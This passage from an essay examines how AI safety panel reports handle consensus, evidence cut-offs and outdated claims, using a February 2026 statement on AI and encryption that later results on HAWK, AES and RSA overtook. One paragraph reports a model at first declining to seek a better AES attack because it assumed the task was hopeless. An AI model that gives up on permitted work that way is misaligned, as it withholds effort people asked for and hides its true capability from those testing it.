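The same report is inconsistent on elections. One of its main findings is that there are "documented cases" of AI-generated deepfakes heavily influencing elections, and the main findings do not mention that this is disputed. A longer account in the chapter on democracy is much more careful. It says that some experts associate the cases it describes with AI-enabled interference while others contest this. In one case, a court annulled a presidential election after allegations that a platform had shown one candidate's content far more often than a rival's. The platform disputed this, and the role of amplification remains contested.

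### What consensus drafting can hide

When many people have to accept a sentence, the easiest solution is often to weaken it. The UN Panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Anyone who thinks this is possible could agree, so readers can't tell whether the members are mildly or extremely worried.

An average can hide disagreement as much as a vague word can. Suppose 30 members of a panel put the chance of some disaster at 1% and ten put it at 30%. The median of 1% leaves out the views of a quarter of the panel, and the mean of 8.25% matches nobody's estimate. "Experts are uncertain" would also be wrong if each member is fairly sure. It is more useful to report that there are two groups, and then to find out what the smaller one knows or assumes that the larger one doesn't.

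Consensus can also make a finding look better supported than it is. A panel of 40 people from many fields may include only three or four specialists on any one subject. If the others don't object, the panel publishes the finding in the name of all 40. The wording can end up too strong or too weak as a result. For example, a strong claim may survive only because few members knew enough to challenge it.

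Describing two camps has the opposite weakness, because phrases like "some experts believe" and "others argue" give each side equal space even if one has a thousand supporters and the other has five.

Published counts would reduce both problems. For each main finding, a panel could report, without names, how many members agreed, how many disagreed and how many felt unqualified to judge. The UN Panel has only eight main findings, so this would take less than a page. The counts would still depend on who was on the panel, and members might hesitate to admit that a subject was beyond them. But a government could treat a finding supported by 38 members differently from one supported by 22.

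### Evidence cut-offs and updates

The 2026 Safety Report came out in February 2026 and draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was already about two months old. Writers need a cut-off because reviewers can't check a text that changes every day. But the cut-off means that a phrase such as "current AI systems" refers to the systems of late 2025, even for someone reading it later.

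A cut-off gives the latest possible date of the evidence, and much of the evidence is older. In an update on what had changed since January 2025, Bengio and colleagues write that more AI agents are being deployed in the real world and cite a chart of 67 of them. The statement is surely true, but the chart comes from a survey carried out in December 2024, before the previous edition appeared, so it isn't evidence of a change since then.

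The UN Panel doesn't state a cut-off date for evidence. Its reference list includes a software company's post from May 2026, so it must have accepted new evidence until a few weeks before publication on 1 July. That made its findings more current on release than the Safety Report's were, but left less time for checking.

Bengio's team has tried to shorten the wait between editions by publishing two short Key Updates in October and November 2025. One covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the other covered technical safeguards and risk management. The updates gave governments newer findings than the 2025 edition, whose text was almost a year old by then, and came out early enough for the 2026 edition to build on them.

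The UN Panel intends its thematic briefs to serve a similar purpose. It has named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects, as well as sectors such as courts and financial markets. The United Nations called the Panel a body "designed to move with the technology". By early December 2026, five months after its preliminary report, the Panel doesn't appear to have issued a brief. The Panel says its next annual report is for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. If no brief appears before then, governments will have to rely on the preliminary report for ten months.

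A simpler option would be for each panel to keep a dated list of errors and outdated statements on its website. Writers could then correct a wrong percentage in an afternoon, without waiting for a brief or a new edition.

### How one sentence about encryption aged

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI was already good at some of the tasks in a cyberattack but lacked abilities needed for other tasks, "such as the precise numerical reasoning needed to break encryption". Part of this was out of date by the end of September.

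Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that a message or website is genuine). HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US government standard, and had survived two years of expert review. The model worked with one researcher, who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography, and found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

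The model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK. For a small version of the scheme, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended strength but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

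Anthropic also reported progress against the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects a large share of the world's data. The variant that the model studied normally scrambles data in ten rounds, but researchers often study weaker versions with fewer. Against seven rounds, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. The attack is still useless in practice, because the attacker would have to persuade the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) considers the HAWK attack much more important, and points out that it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, because the model applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

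The September records concern RSA, an older cryptographic method whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Gudipati (2026) notes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* that Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September, beating a record from February 2020. RSA-260 has 862 bits (binary digits). Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an RSA key of that size is about as secure as a 74-bit key for a cipher like AES, which uses at least 128 bits. Each extra bit in such a cipher's key doubles an attacker's work. PostQuantum.com reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. In both cases, AI coding agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

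| Part of the February statement | What has happened since | Overtaken? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems lack the necessary reasoning | A model found a new weakness in HAWK and a faster attack on seven-round AES | Yes |
| Precise numerical work is what holds them back | Agents used ordinary mathematical software for calculations | Largely, for agents with such tools |
| AI therefore can't break encryption | Full AES is intact, and HAWK was a signature scheme that nobody had deployed. RSA numbers of 862 and 896 bits fell, but modern systems normally use 2,048 or more | Only for short RSA keys |

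The RSA records come closest to breaking encryption in use, because some old systems still have 1,024-bit keys, which Weis thinks many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break. But the records are weak evidence about AI's mathematical reasoning, because the agents contributed software engineering, which the February text already listed among AI's strengths. HAWK is better evidence that the reasoning had improved.

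The statement was probably fair at the time. Anthropic says that only a year before its July results, language models could not analyse even the most basic ciphers. But the wording was weak because it gave a reason for the limit, which made the limit sound more lasting than test results alone would have.

The AES work also shows how easily people can mistake a model's lack of effort for a lack of ability. The model at first declined to look for a better attack, on the grounds that such a heavily studied cipher would have no easy weaknesses. It made progress only after a researcher pointed out that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. Bengio and colleagues had described a very similar problem in their passage on evidence gaps about cyberattacks, warning that tests can fail to draw out a model's true capabilities. They did not attach that warning to the sentence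 about encryption.

The finding could have been worded to stay true after the events of July and September: "In tests published by November 2025, AI systems had not found new weaknesses in modern encryption, but such tests can miss abilities that better tools or instructions would bring out."

Statements about what AI can't do should be treated with the most caution, because one success can disprove them. The same edition says that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible" and that AI models are too large to embed in malicious software. Readers should look for newer evidence before repeating either claim. Records of past harm, such as a fraud, are much less likely to become outdated, because later events don't change what happened.

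### A checklist for readers

Before relying on a finding from either panel, a reader can take these steps:

1. Find the evidence cut-off, then the date when researchers collected the data behind the finding.
2. If the finding says that AI "cannot" or "does not yet" do something, search for newer results.
3. Replace "likely", "plausible" or "may" with a probability range, and check whether the text gives any support for it.
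4. Work out whether the finding describes harm that has happened, behaviour in a test or a forecast.
5. Compare the sentence in the summary with the fuller version in the chapter, and use the more careful one.
6. Read the evidence gaps for the same topic.
7. Where "some experts" disagree with "others", look up who they are and what exactly they dispute.
8. Open the original study for any number that will affect a decision, and check who paid for it.
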